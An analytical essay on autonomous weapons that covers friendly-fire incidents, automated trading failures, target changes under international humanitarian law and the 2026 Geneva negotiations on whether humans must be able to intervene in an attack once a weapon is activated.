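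Bode and Watts could not establish whether the Tor was in automatic or manual mode. They think manual mode more likely, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software should not have confused the two. They warn against treating the case as simple human error, since the operator had a limited radar picture and little time. Their warning is fair, but the machine didn't force the operator to fire, and a rule against firing without permission would have saved the aircraft if the operator had followed it.

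### Army and Navy practice

In a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn and colleagues compare how the US Army used Patriot with how the Navy uses Aegis. The two systems have similar capabilities. Operators of either can identify objects themselves or let software do it, and can approve each shot or let the system fire unless someone stops it.

The services use these options differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, mainly because ballistic missiles leave so little time. The Navy has several qualified sailors help identify an object, even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that the IFF equipment may be faulty and advises sending as many aircraft as possible to look at an object that doesn't answer. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army tended to rely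 on the machine and the Navy on people, and they count the *Vincennes* as evidence that the Navy's approach can also fail.

The comparison shows that the same technical options can leave people with very different roles. It doesn't show which service makes fewer mistakes, because it compares only doctrine and one or two disasters, without counting how often each system was used. The manual also appeared three years after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, so it is weak evidence of how the Navy had trained that crew. Although the manual advises sailors to be sceptical, it also instructs them to assume that an object is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply arrives, which is the same assumption that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew.

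In December 2024, a month after CSET published the comparison, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group in the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), citing the Navy's investigation, reports that the group had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. Part of the correction came from outside the ship's systems, in a radio call saying, "Stop shooting at us." TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that a missile from the cruiser also narrowly missed a second jet, whose crew watched the missile fall into the sea. The group had been in the Red Sea for only a week, and Houthi forces had just attacked it, earlier than expected.

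On 4 December 2026 an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 in the Middle East, and the pilot ejected. Phillips (2026) reports in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* that the military blamed "incorrect targeting", which could mean an error by a person or by software. Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, counts four American fighter jets lost to apparent friendly fire in that war.

### Losses at machine speed

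Financial markets provide better measurements of how much damage automated systems can do before anyone corrects them, because exchanges record every trade to a fraction of a second.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment firm used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to a report US regulators published that September, the program set its selling pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. This increased the volume, so the program sold faster. In the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28 p.m., the futures lost more than 5% of their value.

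Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in these futures for five seconds. That was too little time for anyone to diagnose the problem, but the safeguard did not depend on a diagnosis. The pause interrupted the cycle of selling and gave buyers time to place orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

However, the pause applied only to the futures. Many individual shares kept falling, and some sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities because their prices were at least 60% away from the securities' values moments before. Economists still disagree about how much the selling program contributed to the crash, but the timing of the pause and the recovery is well documented.

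Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had no such pause on 1 August 2012. A technician had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers, and when the market opened, the eighth began running old code that kept sending orders because it did not track which ones it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, the firm turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute of delay.

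The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, described how Knight's response went wrong. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alarms and nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, engineers suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. That made those servers run the old code as well, and the losses grew. Stopping all trading would have required much less understanding of the fault than repairing the system, just as an operator can order a gun to hold fire without knowing why it is shooting.

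### Could a war start the same way?

Scharre and others worry about a "flash war", in which opposing autonomous weapons react to each other faster than leaders can intervene. Suppose two countries patrol a disputed border with armed drones. One drone misreads a sharp turn as an attack and fires. The other side's drones fire back, nearby air defences join in, and both governments learn of the fighting only after dozens of aircraft are down. As with rival trading programs in a market, each side's software is secret and reacts to the other's, so nobody can test beforehand how the two will interact.

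A conflict is harder to pause than a market. An exchange sees every order and can stop all the traders at once, but two enemies have no referee they both obey. Either government can halt its own weapons, but doing so alone may expose it to attack. Hotlines help only as fast as people can talk. Low prices also attract buyers, which slows a market crash, whereas weakness in a conflict may invite another attack.

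The ability to cancel trades only partly distinguishes market failures from weapon failures. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of 2010, but in Knight's case they cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks involved, and the firm needed a $400 million rescue to survive. Even so, deaths are irreversible, while investors can replace lost money. Wrong attacks also give the other side a reason to keep fighting after the software fault is gone.

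Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. Traders' programs can send thousands of orders a second to a market anywhere in the world, but weapons have to be within range, need time to fly and run out of ammunition. Most weapons are also not connected in a way that would let one shot trigger the rest. A clash between two groups of drones would probably end within minutes as they ran out of weapons, and whether a larger war followed would depend on what people decided next. They would have to decide while some of their comrades were dead or missing, and without a reliable account of who had fired first.

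No flash war has been documented. The F-16 and the Patriot battery in Iraq targeted each other by mistake, but a pilot decided to attack, and the exchange stopped after that one attack. The financial cases are therefore much stronger evidence that automated systems can do great damage before people correct them than that a war would begin this way. They also support automatic limits that work even when nobody understands the fault. Each armed force could apply such limits to its own weapons without an enemy's cooperation.

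### Are such accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of a study of Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and if the system is also tightly coupled, each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. Small failures that would be harmless alone can then combine into a disaster.

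The Tornado shooting fits this description well. The crew could have survived any one of the silent transmitter, the missing code, the delayed radio equipment or the ordinary descent alone. Perrow also argued that safety devices can cause accidents because they add complexity. The launchers on standby before the F/A-18 shooting are almost a textbook case of this.

Researchers at Berkeley replied that some organisations run hazardous systems for decades with remarkably few disasters. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, and found constant training, people who checked one another's work, and junior staff who could halt an operation when they saw danger. Another common example is the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which began after the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 and has never had a submarine lost while certified under it.

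These successes come mostly from work that the same people practise every day under familiar conditions. A Patriot crew, by contrast, may wait months for its first real target, and an enemy will try to create a situation the crew has never seen. Hawley found that the army also reassigned soldiers before they had acquired enough expertise. Even the carriers' safety record concerns launching and landing aircraft more than identifying them in battle, as the *Gettysburg* showed.

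*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) analysed the Tornado case with a method from the engineer Nancy Leveson that is less fatalistic than Perrow's theory. Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its commanders, rules and training, so reliable parts cannot guarantee it. Systems tend to drift towards higher risk, but the drift is predictable, and people can notice and reverse it.

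Patriot's history supports Leveson on this point. In 1992, after the army had begun to rely on automatic mode, Hawley wrote a paper warning the army of the problems automation would cause in air defence. A technical specialist on the team that investigated the 2003 shootings later read it and told Hawley that it had "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot in the war.

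## Target changes after the weapon has been activated

A target change can happen without anyone making a mistake, whereas the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft had misidentified their targets. People choose a lawful target and activate a weapon that works as designed. Then the facts or their orders change, and the attack becomes unlawful, pointless or less urgent than another attack.

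Engineers can make emergencies rarer by finding faults before anyone uses the weapon, but testing cannot prevent target changes, such as a bus picking up new passengers. News of a target change also often comes from outside the weapon, for example from a telephone call between two governments, so even an operator who watches the console closely may learn of it late. A faulty weapon should usually stop all attacks, whereas after a target change it may need to spare only one vehicle in a column, because the others remain lawful targets.

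### What can change

A target can lose its military character. A hotel is a lawful target while troops use it as a barracks and becomes civilian again when they leave, though it may look the same from the air.

A fighter can surrender or collapse from a wound in a second or two. Because this happens at the target, the weapon's camera may record it even if nobody at headquarters hears of it.

A target can remain military while civilians move close to it. On 12 April 1999, an American crew attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica, Serbia, with a camera-guided weapon. A passenger train came on to the bridge just before the weapon hit. NATO's commander said that the crew saw the train less than a second before impact. A critic who analysed the cockpit video thought they had longer, but a committee of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal concluded that even on the critic's estimate they probably had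 less than seven or eight seconds to react. The crew then aimed a second weapon at the far end of the bridge and hit the train again, because the train had slid forward. At least ten people died. The committee thought the first strike did not justify an investigation, but its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in the second, when they already knew about the train.

An enemy tank generally remains a military objective after a ceasefire or a recall, but attacking it would break the agreement or the order. If a ceasefire has a fixed starting time, planners can set a weapon to stop searching before then. But news of a sudden ceasefire has to pass down the chain of command to every crew with a weapon in the air. Landmines, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes as rudimentary autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International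 Humanitarian Law* (2026), can still kill people decades after a war has ended.

A more urgent target may also turn up elsewhere. Redirecting a weapon takes longer than calling it off, because somebody has to identify and check the new target. Failing to redirect usually means losing an opportunity, not breaking a rule. But attackers who can choose between targets of similar military value must pick the one likely to endanger civilians least, so finding a target that puts fewer civilians at risk can be a legal reason to switch.

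In a 2018 talk, published as Carnegie Council's *Army of None*, Scharre described a harder case: a combat drone loses its communications link and then finds a mobile missile launcher that nobody knew was there. Its programmers must decide in advance whether it may attack such "targets of opportunity". If it may, no person checks the launcher before the drone attacks.

### What the law requires

The main rules are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but the ICRC considers the rules described here customary law, which binds every state.

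Article 57 requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack. At Grdelica, a crew that noticed the train in time could have suspended the attack until the train had crossed.

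Article 41 protects people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because they are in the enemy's power, have clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or are too badly wounded or ill to defend themselves. They are protected only while they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape, so a wounded soldier who keeps shooting remains a lawful target. The rule also covers people whom the attacker did not recognise as out of the fight but should have in the circumstances. According to a legal commentary quoted by the Case Matrix Network, this protection covers the time between when a soldier stops fighting and when the enemy takes the soldier prisoner.

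These duties require only what is "feasible", meaning what is practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. ICRC's *Precautions in attack* lists some of these considerations, including the urgency of destroying the target, the range and accuracy of the available weapons, the safety of the attacker's own forces and the alternatives open to them. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adds that the negotiators of the 1970s rejected as unrealistic a draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified a target as military. A commander who has done everything feasible therefore has not broken the duty to verify just because the target turns out to be civilian.

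The Protocol's rule on cancelling attacks does not include the word "feasible", although the ICRC includes it when restating the rule as customary law. The words "becomes apparent" leave a larger gap, because a crew that isn't watching the target won't notice that it has changed. An armed force could seemingly avoid the duty by using weapons without cameras or radios.

The ICRC closes much of this gap by treating the choice of weapon as a precaution in itself. If attackers can feasibly use a weapon that lets a person intervene, and doing so would reduce harm to civilians, the law may require them to use it. They can't excuse the lack of intervention by saying that the weapon they chose was too fast. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that also teaches IHL, writes that armed forces cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. States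 disagree about how much reassessment this requires during an attack.

### The bus

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes. Invented times make it easier to see when the bus is a lawful target.

| Time | What happens | Is the bus a lawful target? |
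|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The bus carries soldiers to the front, and a planner identifies it | Yes |
| 9:10 | A crew activates a weapon that will search for this type of bus | Yes |
| 9:30 | The soldiers get off, and the bus drives away empty | Only if it is going to fetch more soldiers |
| 9:45 | Villagers get on | No |
| 9:50 | The weapon finds the bus and attacks | No |

An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. At 9:10 the bus qualifies because of its use. "Purpose" means intended future use, so at 9:30 its status depends on where the driver is going next. By 9:45 it meets neither condition. But its shape, heat and engine noise have hardly changed since 9:00, so the weapon still correctly identifies it as the type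 of bus it was programmed to find.

Adding a human supervisor may not save the villagers. A supervisor who first looks at the video at 9:50 also sees a bus of the right type, perhaps with people inside, but one who has followed the bus since 9:00 has seen the soldiers leave and knows the reason for the attack is gone. To catch this kind of change, an armed force needs continuous observation or a source on the ground, as well as a button that stops the attack.

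A planner who thinks at 9:10 that the bus might soon return to civilian use should not activate the weapon. According to the ICRC, users must allow for every reasonably foreseeable change between activation and strike, and ensure that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it. This standard is very hard to meet for buses and other vehicles that alternate between military and civilian use.

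### Why the ICRC would limit the targets

The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as warships, tanks, military radars and missiles. A tank remains a military object all day, and few civilian objects look like one. By contrast, a weapon that targets the utility trucks used by enemy soldiers could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. The expert group's December 2025 draft contained this restriction, but the chair's later text omitted it. In August 2026, the ICRC asked for it to be restored.

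This restriction reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A tank's crew can surrender, or the attacker's own side can capture the tank and drive it home, as Ukrainian troops have done with many Russian ones. Civilians can also walk past a tank that is still a lawful target, which is why the ICRC would allow these weapons only where no civilians are present.

The ICRC would go further and ban all autonomous weapons that target people. It argues that a person's status can change within seconds and often depends on context. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender can look much like one about to shoulder it and fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate. Wounded soldiers may lie still, thrash about in pain or stagger towards the enemy for help.

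Using many weapons together makes this problem worse. If an armed force sends a swarm of drones that cannot recognise the wounded, later drones could attack people whom earlier ones had already disabled. The ICRC thinks this could break the legal rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. It also points out that a stricter rule for weapons that target people has a precedent, because states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 but not anti-vehicle mines.

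### Can a machine recognise surrender?

The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks critics demand too much. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2025), he argues that Article 41 protects people who *clearly* express an intention to surrender, so an attacker doesn't have to detect unexpressed intentions. Soldiers who want to surrender have to show it by putting down their weapons and raising their hands, and a machine can learn to recognize these actions. An infantryman in a trench can see and hear much more than a pilot flying over it when identifying the wounded, and the law judges each of them by the information reasonably available at the time. Wood would judge the user of an autonomous weapon similarly.

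Wood is right about the wording of the law, but his evidence about what the weapons can do is weak. His claim that existing weapons can recognise surrender rests on two 2015 articles about South Korean sentry guns, and he describes these abilities only as reported. He also concedes that an autonomous weapon needs at least some way to recognise people who are out of the fight, unless its users deploy it so that it cannot kill those already wounded, for example by limiting it to a single strike.

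Enemy soldiers may also deceive the weapon. Scharre imagines soldiers who learn that a machine holds its fire when it detects raised arms, and who then keep advancing with their arms up. A person would soon recognize the trick. Article 37 of the Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to surrender. That wording may not cover a soldier who raises his hands only to make a drone fly away.

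Soldiers in Ukraine have recently surrendered to machines, but this does not mean that the machines recognised the surrender. In January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered to an armed Ukrainian ground robot near Lyman. The robot's manufacturer released video of the event, and Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* (2026) called the robot autonomous. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes it as remotely piloted. If that is correct, a person watching the robot's video feed recognised the surrender.

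Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister at the time, said that more than 100 Russian soldiers surrendered to drone units that winter. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, reports that operators kept the soldiers in view and guided them to Ukrainian positions. In a video from March, according to Charter 97's summary of a *Forbes* article, operators used a drone's loudspeaker to tell soldiers to raise their hands and follow it. Such instructions are a practical answer to the worry that a soldier won't know how to signal surrender to a machine. But Fedorov's figure comes from one side of the war and includes only soldiers who managed to surrender, and nobody knows how many tried and were killed.

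A soldier who surrenders to a drone and follows it across open ground is already protected from attack, even though no enemy is near enough to take him prisoner. If another unit has autonomous drones searching the same area for people, the operator who accepted his surrender has to tell that unit before one of its drones finds him.

### Time since the last human check

The longer a weapon flies after a person last checked the target, the more likely it is that something has changed. Suppose a lawful target has a constant 10% hourly rate of ceasing to be one, a number invented for this example. The probability that it has changed after a given time is

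probability of a change = 1 − e^(−0.1 × hours since the last check)

| Time since the last human check | Probability that the target has changed |
|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 0.1% |
| 5 minutes | 0.8% |
| 10 minutes | 1.7% |
| 2 hours | 18% |
| 2½ hours | 22% |

When the wait is short, doubling it roughly doubles the risk. Shortening the wait from two hours to ten minutes cuts the risk to less than a tenth of what it was.

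An operator can achieve the same reduction during a two-hour flight by checking the target every ten minutes, provided each check reveals any change. If half of the relevant changes don't show on the video, as with the bus, the checks lower the risk at the end of the flight only from 18% to about 10%.

The ICRC writes that changes become more likely as the area grows, the operation lasts longer and the situation becomes more fluid. Suppose the weapon can attack any of 20 vehicles, each changing independently at the same hourly rate. The probability that at least one of them is no longer a lawful target is 15% after five minutes and 98% after two hours. A commander who has to make sure that every possible strike is lawful could hardly activate the weapon for two hours.

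In practice, the rate at which targets change varies. A munitions factory may remain a target for years and a commandeered taxi for fifteen minutes. Some changes are predictable, such as the end of a school day or the start of an agreed ceasefire. Surrenders are probably most likely just after an attack begins, so a human check one minute before the first strike is weak evidence that soldiers alive one minute after it are still valid targets. In that case, the risk rises much faster than the table suggests.

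### The comparison with shells and missiles

The strongest objection to requiring that people be able to intervene after activation is that armed forces have never been able to do so with most of their weapons. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, a Javelin or many other guided missiles after launch, and few lawyers consider these weapons unlawful for that reason. Wood argues that an autonomous weapon is "fundamentally akin" to them because people decide to attack, and everything after launch follows from that decision, whether through gravity or software. Heller similarly argues that people make the decision to kill when they set the rules for which targets the weapon may attack.

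The usual reply is that an autonomous weapon may choose its target long after the last human judgement. Scharre compares a fire-and-forget missile to a police dog sent after a particular suspect, and a weapon that searches a wide area to a stray dog that decides for itself whom to attack. At the invented rate, the risk of a target change is about 0.7% during a HARM's 4.5-minute flight and 22% during a Harpy's 2.5-hour search. The 22% figure understates the Harpy's risk because it assumes that a person checked the particular radar at the start, which a Harpy crew usually can't do.

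Sari's reading of the law supports this reply. The duty to verify concerns the particular object under attack, so knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher and not a lorry. People who choose a specific target can verify it before launch, but if the weapon finds the target itself, they can't finish verifying it when they activate the weapon, and the duty continues until somebody or something has identified the object. The ICRC's position is similarly demanding, but for a different reason. It holds that each attack begins at activation, when a person can still make a legal judgement, and so requires that person to judge every possible strike in advance.

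But the reply does not clearly separate autonomous weapons from older ones. A cruise missile that flies 1,600 kilometres at 880 kilometres per hour is in the air for almost two hours, and older models could not be redirected in flight. Judged by time alone, such a missile would be about as risky as a loitering munition. It is more acceptable because planners usually send it against fixed targets, such as bunkers, whose status seldom changes in two hours. Some missiles have also searched for their own targets. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk that flew a search pattern over the horizon to look for Soviet ships. The navy retired it in the 1990s, and people familiar with it told Scharre about a practical problem: a ship carried few of these expensive missiles, and it made little sense to fire one without knowing where the enemy was.

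Some autonomous weapons strike almost immediately. Trophy, a system that protects tanks, selects and hits an incoming grenade within a fraction of a second, and a grenade in flight doesn't change status the way a soldier can by surrendering or a building can by returning to civilian use.

Wood's comparison is therefore a good argument against requiring every weapon to be recallable, but it doesn't show that a two-hour search is as acceptable as a shell's 40-second flight. He is probably right that only people act in the legal sense. That determines who is responsible for a decision, but it doesn't affect how quickly the information behind the decision becomes outdated. Wood partly accepts this, writing that a weapon without limits on its time and area could be a grave danger. The time since someone last checked the target and the rate at which such targets change are more useful for judging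 a particular attack than the label "autonomous".

### Could the weapon notice first?

The weapon may be closer to the target than any person. If a child runs into the road four seconds before impact, the operator in the earlier invented example, who typically takes eight seconds to respond, would stop the attack only about 8% of the time. Onboard software could start a turn within a fraction of a second, without a radio link. Heller expects that better sensors and AI will eventually let autonomous weapons comply with IHL more reliably than soldiers, who get tired, frightened and angry.

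Weapons may eventually be able to detect target changes themselves, and for some changes this is already plausible. A weapon that homes in on radar signals can detect at once that a signal has stopped, and image recognition can find people near a vehicle. An armed force could also let the software break off an attack by itself without letting it start one. However, the ICRC does not accept that features such as automatic deactivation are enough on their own to meet the duty to take precautions.

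The argument is much weaker when the change leaves no trace at the target. A drone's camera cannot show that two governments signed a ceasefire ten minutes ago, or that the soldiers who were on the bus at 9:00 got off at 9:30. People elsewhere may know these things, but that helps only if the information reaches the weapon before it strikes.

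## Whether a person must be able to intervene during an attack

An official who learns of a ceasefire ten minutes before a drone strikes can prevent the strike only if the drone still accepts orders. States disagree about whether the law requires them to keep the ability to intervene. Some think a sound judgement before activation can be enough, while others think people must also be able to act on a new judgement whenever the law calls for one. Few states want constant human supervision of every weapon, so they disagree less than slogans about "human control" suggest.

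### The two arguments

The case for relying on judgement before activation runs roughly as follows:

1. The law requires people to take precautions and to attack only lawful targets, but it doesn't prescribe how they must control a weapon.
2. Before activating a weapon, people can restrict its targets, area and running time, and judge whether its foreseeable effects will be lawful.
3. If they have judged this properly, the law may require nothing more of them until the weapon has finished.
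4. So people can use a weapon lawfully even if nobody can intervene once it is active.

The case for requiring the ability to intervene is different:

1. The law sometimes requires people to judge an attack again while it is under way, because Article 57 demands constant care and circumstances change.
2. A new judgement protects people near the target only if it changes what the weapon does.
3. So whenever the law requires a new judgement, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon.
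4. An armed force that can't ensure this should not use the weapon in that situation.

Each argument works well for some weapons, the first for Trophy and the second for a loitering munition that searches for two hours.

The harder case is a weapon that can no longer receive orders when the law would otherwise require a new judgement. The law requires only what is feasible, so a defender of the first argument can say that the duty to reconsider lapses once the weapon is out of reach. The ICRC replies that choosing the weapon was itself a precaution.

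That reply is weaker if the user chose a weapon with a radio link and the link then fails, though such a failure is foreseeable on a front where the enemy jams radios every day.

### The exchange in Geneva

The CCW expert group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the second day, it debated four draft paragraphs on the law and the human role. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is a machine-generated transcript of that day's afternoon meeting.

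The chair's draft would let people control a weapon directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that using the weapon would comply with IHL. Ordering a weapon to break off an attack would be direct control, and limiting its search area beforehand would be indirect. Pakistan's delegate objected to the word "provided". If read as a condition, it would let a state satisfy the whole paragraph by deciding in good faith beforehand that the attack would be lawful, regardless of whether the state could control the weapon afterwards.

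Ireland had proposed other wording that morning. It did not consider constant direct control necessary, but said people must "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" and keep it "throughout the operation of the system".

Singapore replied that this was "impossible to operationalise". It gave the example of an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, when a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. This is a good objection for the last seconds before an interception, but not for all of air defence. The crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute, and the officers who spared the second F/A-18 used their extra time to examine its flight data. Singapore also thought the Irish wording contradicted the notion of autonomy. That seems wrong, since many autonomous weapons accept orders after activation.

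Finland made the objection more general, arguing that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. It suggested deleting "throughout the operation of the system" from Ireland's sentence, which would have answered the objection.

Israel had long opposed the phrase "human judgment and control" because it was concerned that readers would infer a duty of continuous supervision, and it welcomed the chair's new order, "control and human judgment". Israel holds that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it. Its delegate also wanted to drop the requirement that people determine whether each use will be lawful. Under Israel's wording, people would exercise control, directly or indirectly, provided that the use complied with IHL. But states must comply with IHL anyway, so this wording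 would add nothing to the law. Israel would probably not see that as a flaw, because it considers existing law sufficient.

The United States had gone further in March. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It argued that existing law already requires judgement where it matters, that a fixed standard would handicap forces whose enemies ignore it, and that the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the mission. A system that shoots down drones, for instance, may need less human input than a loitering munition over a city.

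Pakistan objected to this kind of wording. If people only have to act with care, it argued, a commander who was diligent has done everything required, "whatever the system was capable of doing". Taking care does not give people the capacity to act, so the crew of a Harpy can plan a launch with great care and still be unable to recall it.

Norway tried to clear up the misunderstanding about constant control. Its delegate agreed that a judgement before activation can be enough, but said it isn't always, because the duty of constant care requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. If the law requires a judgement at a certain moment, people must be able to apply it to the weapon then. Norway therefore amended Ireland's text so that the capacity to act explicitly included cases "where reassessment is required by changing circumstances".

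On this reading, Singapore's missile defence may be acceptable. If the operators have checked for friendly aircraft and nothing they could learn in the last five seconds would call for a new judgement, they don't need to be able to intervene in that time. The Norwegian version therefore avoids most of the objections to the Irish one. Its weakness is that states also disagree about when the law requires a reassessment.

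Sri Lanka took a stricter position than Norway. It called indirect control a legal loophole and wanted continuous oversight, though it was willing to look for a compromise.

The ICRC's delegate said that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over a weapon, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. This position avoids the usual comparison with artillery, because a gunner can't steer a shell after firing but largely controls its effects through the choice of shell, target and moment. A weapon that searches for hours gives its user less of this control, so the user has to make up for it in another way.

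The ICRC still wanted users to be able to intervene. The draft listed measures of control, including the ability to deactivate a weapon in good time. The ICRC considered all of them necessary for every autonomous weapon, although the details could vary. It pointed out that the draft required only that users be able to deactivate a weapon, not that they do so. Canada, Israel and Australia regarded the list as a set of options.

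The United States accepted only some items on the list as always necessary: a chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects and measures to limit civilian harm. It also proposed a new measure, under which users would redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise monitor and intervene, "to the extent feasible". Its delegate was responding to Ireland's worry that a long time could pass between the human judgement and the strike. The United States did not dispute that people may have to intervene, but it denied that they always can.

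A hypothetical case shows why these phrases matter. A drone without a radio link is sent to search a valley for two hours. After 40 minutes, headquarters learns that refugees have begun to cross the valley, which nobody could have expected at launch.

| Proposed wording | Have the drone's users met it? |
|---|---|
| Chair's draft, as Pakistan read it | Yes, because they determined beforehand that the attack would be lawful |
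| Israel | Yes, if they have complied with the rest of IHL |
| United States | Probably, unless "feasible" also covers the decision to use a drone without a link |
| Ireland, as amended by Norway | No, because they cannot act on a new judgement |

All four answers would be "no" if the users should have foreseen the refugees. The wordings lead to different answers only for changes that careful people did not expect.

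### Who may change the mission

A person can intervene by calling off an attack or by giving the weapon a different task. The chair's draft allowed substantial changes to a weapon's mission parameters only if a human made or authorised them. Human Rights Watch, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), recommended keeping this safeguard, along with the ability to deactivate the weapon.

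Israel wanted to forbid only modifications that would violate IHL, since software may lawfully update itself within limits that people have already set. China feared that the draft could imply a requirement for constant human control. Belgium thought the safeguard was too loose, because the draft would let a weapon propose a new mission to someone who works for its manufacturer and proceed with that person's approval. Belgium asked that the approval come from someone operating the system.

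The Belgian point matters for target changes because if a drone finds a more urgent target, whoever approves the switch has to know what else is happening in the area, and an engineer at the manufacturer usually doesn't. The problem with Israel's version is that it would require the software to stay within the law when redirecting the drone, but wouldn't require anyone to check this beforehand.

### What the group adopted

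The paragraphs that the group adopted by consensus on 4 September lean towards the view that judgement beforehand can suffice, although they don't rule out the other view. According to the chair's description a week later, in a United Nations transcript, they require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, specify how people exercise these, and list relevant measures. The chair did not mention any general duty to keep the capacity to intervene. The phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict" is also close to the wording the United States had proposed on the Tuesday.

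According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said just before the adoption that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that one of the measures allows a weapon to act by itself within mission parameters authorised by a person. Nobody contradicted this in that meeting. However, Turkey spoke only for itself, and Norway could accept most of its statement because Norway had never asked for constant control either.

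The United States also compromised by accepting that the word "control" would stay in the text. A week later, Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for ensuring compliance with the law, but that each state should decide its form. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

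Human Rights Watch noted that the text no longer refers to predictability and reliability. This weakens the position the text otherwise favours, because people who can't intervene depend on predicting what the weapon will do. Part of the idea remains in the chair's summary, which bases the measures against risk on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. But people could understand that a weapon behaves erratically in fog, and it would still be unpredictable there.

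The Review Conference in November left the matter open. It gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an international instrument and postponed the decision on whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

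### The same question in a contract

Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, disagreed over how the military could use those models. Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that select and attack targets without any human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might one day be critical for national defence, but current AI models were not reliable enough for them. The Pentagon said it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but it would not accept a supplier's restriction. The Lieber Institute writes that the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use", and that its later agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

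Anthropic's stated objection was to unreliable software, so a sufficiently reliable model could resolve it, even in a weapon that nobody can recall. The Pentagon's formula permits whatever the law permits, but the delegations in Geneva could not agree on what the law permits.

### Deciding everything in advance

If nobody will be able to intervene during an attack, people have to make all their decisions before activating the weapon. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the fullest account of how they could do this responsibly. It proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients record which treatments they want once they can no longer decide for themselves. A control directive would govern an autonomous system while it is out of contact or acting too fast or too slowly for people to follow.

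A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would run the mission many times on a simulated battlefield. So that people could follow each decision, they would slow down a system that reacts in milliseconds and speed up one that patrols the ocean for weeks. They would then write down what the system may do and which conditions trigger each action, and the commander would sign the directive. During the mission, the software would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive, follow the instructions that apply and keep records for later review.

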